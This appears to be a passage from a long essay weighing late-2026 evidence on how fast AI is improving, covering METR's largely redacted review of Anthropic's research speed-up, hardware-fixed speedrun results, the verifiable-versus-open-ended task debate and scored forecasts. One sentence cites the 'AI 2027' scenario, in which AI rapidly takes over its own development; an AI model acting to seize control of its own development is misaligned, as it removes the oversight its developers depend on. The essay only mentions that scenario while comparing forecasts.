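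METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was that Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

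METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR calls the estimate very uncertain but is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

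Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. By the three grades of evidence, the result falls between announced and checked, because outsiders examined it but nobody else can repeat their examination.

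There are signs that Anthropic understated its recent progress, even though a company might exaggerate to impress customers and investors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic had a reason to keep its estimate below two because a twofold speed-up mattered to its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

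| Evidence | Points to | Who has an interest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 panel | Limits on scaling, but continued rapid progress | No AI company ran the study | OpenAI's loss record, published twelve days later |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Faster pretraining gains in 2026 | OpenAI benefits from appearing to be ahead, though the data also help its rivals | The test text and the computing power used |
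| METR at Anthropic | Models improving about twice as fast | METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic controlled the redactions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI assistance was the main cause. In a comment on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The usual explanation for that jump is reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models show no jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so the same technique may have produced its gains later there. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. Neither explanation predicts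 a slowdown. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now hold steady at the higher level, and if AI assistance is the main cause, it should keep rising.

A faster pace also doesn't mean that runaway progress is near. In a separate September article, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Each advance speeds up research but leaves harder problems for the next round. If one advance makes researchers only 20% faster and the next equal advance takes twice as much research, that next advance will take 1.7 times as long unless the company adds people or computers. Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. November's evidence has superseded that claim, but his argument about the loop doesn't depend on it. He still expects very rapid progress by the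 standards of almost any other technology.

### Whether only the hardware improved

Researchers can test whether methods have improved by holding the hardware fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants race to train a small language model to a set loss on the same eight Nvidia chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025, a drop that only better methods could have produced. By April 2026 AI agents had contributed four of the more recent improvements, though some of the ideas may have been in their training text. Developers have also used Muon, an optimizer from the contest, to train large models such as Kimi K2.

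The contest model is tiny, so it can't show how much methods matter at full scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency had improved about sixfold a year, meaning that reaching a given level of ability took about a sixth as much computing as it had a year earlier. If computing power also grew 3.3-fold a year, the combined effect was equivalent to a twentyfold yearly increase in computing power. By Hoffmann's formula, that would halve the removable loss in about a year and a half, instead of almost four years with growth in computing power alone. This combined estimate is rough because Ho's team worked from benchmark scores and Hoffmann's from loss.

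Developers also say that methods are important. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led an influential early study of scaling laws. He says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than the last row of Hoffmann's table, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, but he seems unlikely to have invented it, because rivals could infer from a low figure that they could catch up without more chips.

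AI's recent progress, like its earlier progress since ELIZA, has therefore come from new ideas as well as faster machines. Researchers need computing power both to find out which new ideas work and to train the final model, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Tasks that nobody can quickly check

A better reason for doubt is that the fastest gains may be confined to verifiable tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think people and organizations will determine how quickly AI has effects.

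Their view fits METR's finding that none of the tests its models designed were useful. It also fits OpenAI's records, which show wide differences between types of task. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning works best on answers that a program can grade.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. In his view, AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Some of his evidence is stronger than the rest:

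| Todd's evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Models' ratings of over a thousand arguments in philosophy and AI safety are getting closer to experts' ratings, and on trend would match human experts in the first half of 2028 | Rating an argument is easier than thinking of a good one |
| Models are getting better at designing efficient machine-learning experiments, with faster gains since early 2026 | The benchmark scores the outcome, so the task is partly verifiable |
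| On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November | It still failed about 84% |
| Books that are more than a quarter AI-generated take about 10% of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023 | Sales don't measure quality |

The legal benchmark is the best of these, because its tasks resemble a lawyer's work and the rise is large. Todd also quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, whose change of mind is striking but is one executive's impression. Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced finance degrees did in weeks or months.

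Both sides could be right. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 20% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 5% to 30% on open-ended ones. The gap has grown from 15 points to 60, which Kapoor and colleagues could fairly call a chasm. But the open-ended score has also risen sixfold, and Todd could fairly describe that as rapid progress. Their real disagreement is about whether performance on open-ended tasks will soon catch up.

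Todd argues that AI will also improve at tasks that are hard to verify, because verifiability is a matter of degree. Developers can still train a model on work that takes a week to judge, though more slowly, and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to others. He thinks four more years of present trends would probably produce superhuman ability at many hard-to-verify tasks. It could take as little as a year if AI discovers more efficient ways to learn, and he thinks finding them is probably a verifiable task.

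That last step is the weakest. Researchers can test a learning method quickly on a small model, as the speedrun shows, but checking whether the method teaches good judgment is as hard as checking judgment itself. The evidence against a general slowdown is therefore very strong for verifiable tasks but only moderate for other tasks. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Experts could provide better evidence by grading open-ended work without knowing who or what produced it, and repeating this for each generation of models.

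### How the forecasts turned out

People who expect a plateau and people who expect an explosion can both explain almost any result afterwards, so forecasts made in advance are a useful check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies, whom many people suspect of hype, were more accurate and only slightly too optimistic.

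Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. He predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July.

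These predictions underestimated progress, whereas Simon and Minsky overestimated it in the 1960s. The errors count heavily against anyone who predicted a plateau for 2025 or 2026, but less against Kapoor and colleagues, because a mathematics benchmark is about as easy to check as any task, and revenue is weak evidence of what customers gain.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than the evidence shows. By Naam's calculation, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development, implied 80% time horizons 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's records of its own work and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Correcting for impossible tasks and different ways of counting hours would shrink those ratios too, but the corrections would have to be very large to eliminate the gap.

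Cotra's January forecast was too low, and her March forecast may have been too high. In January she guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, when the existing trend pointed to just under 20, and gave about an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. In March she predicted 100-plus hours. The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range and less than half her March prediction. The comparison is loose, because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks by then.
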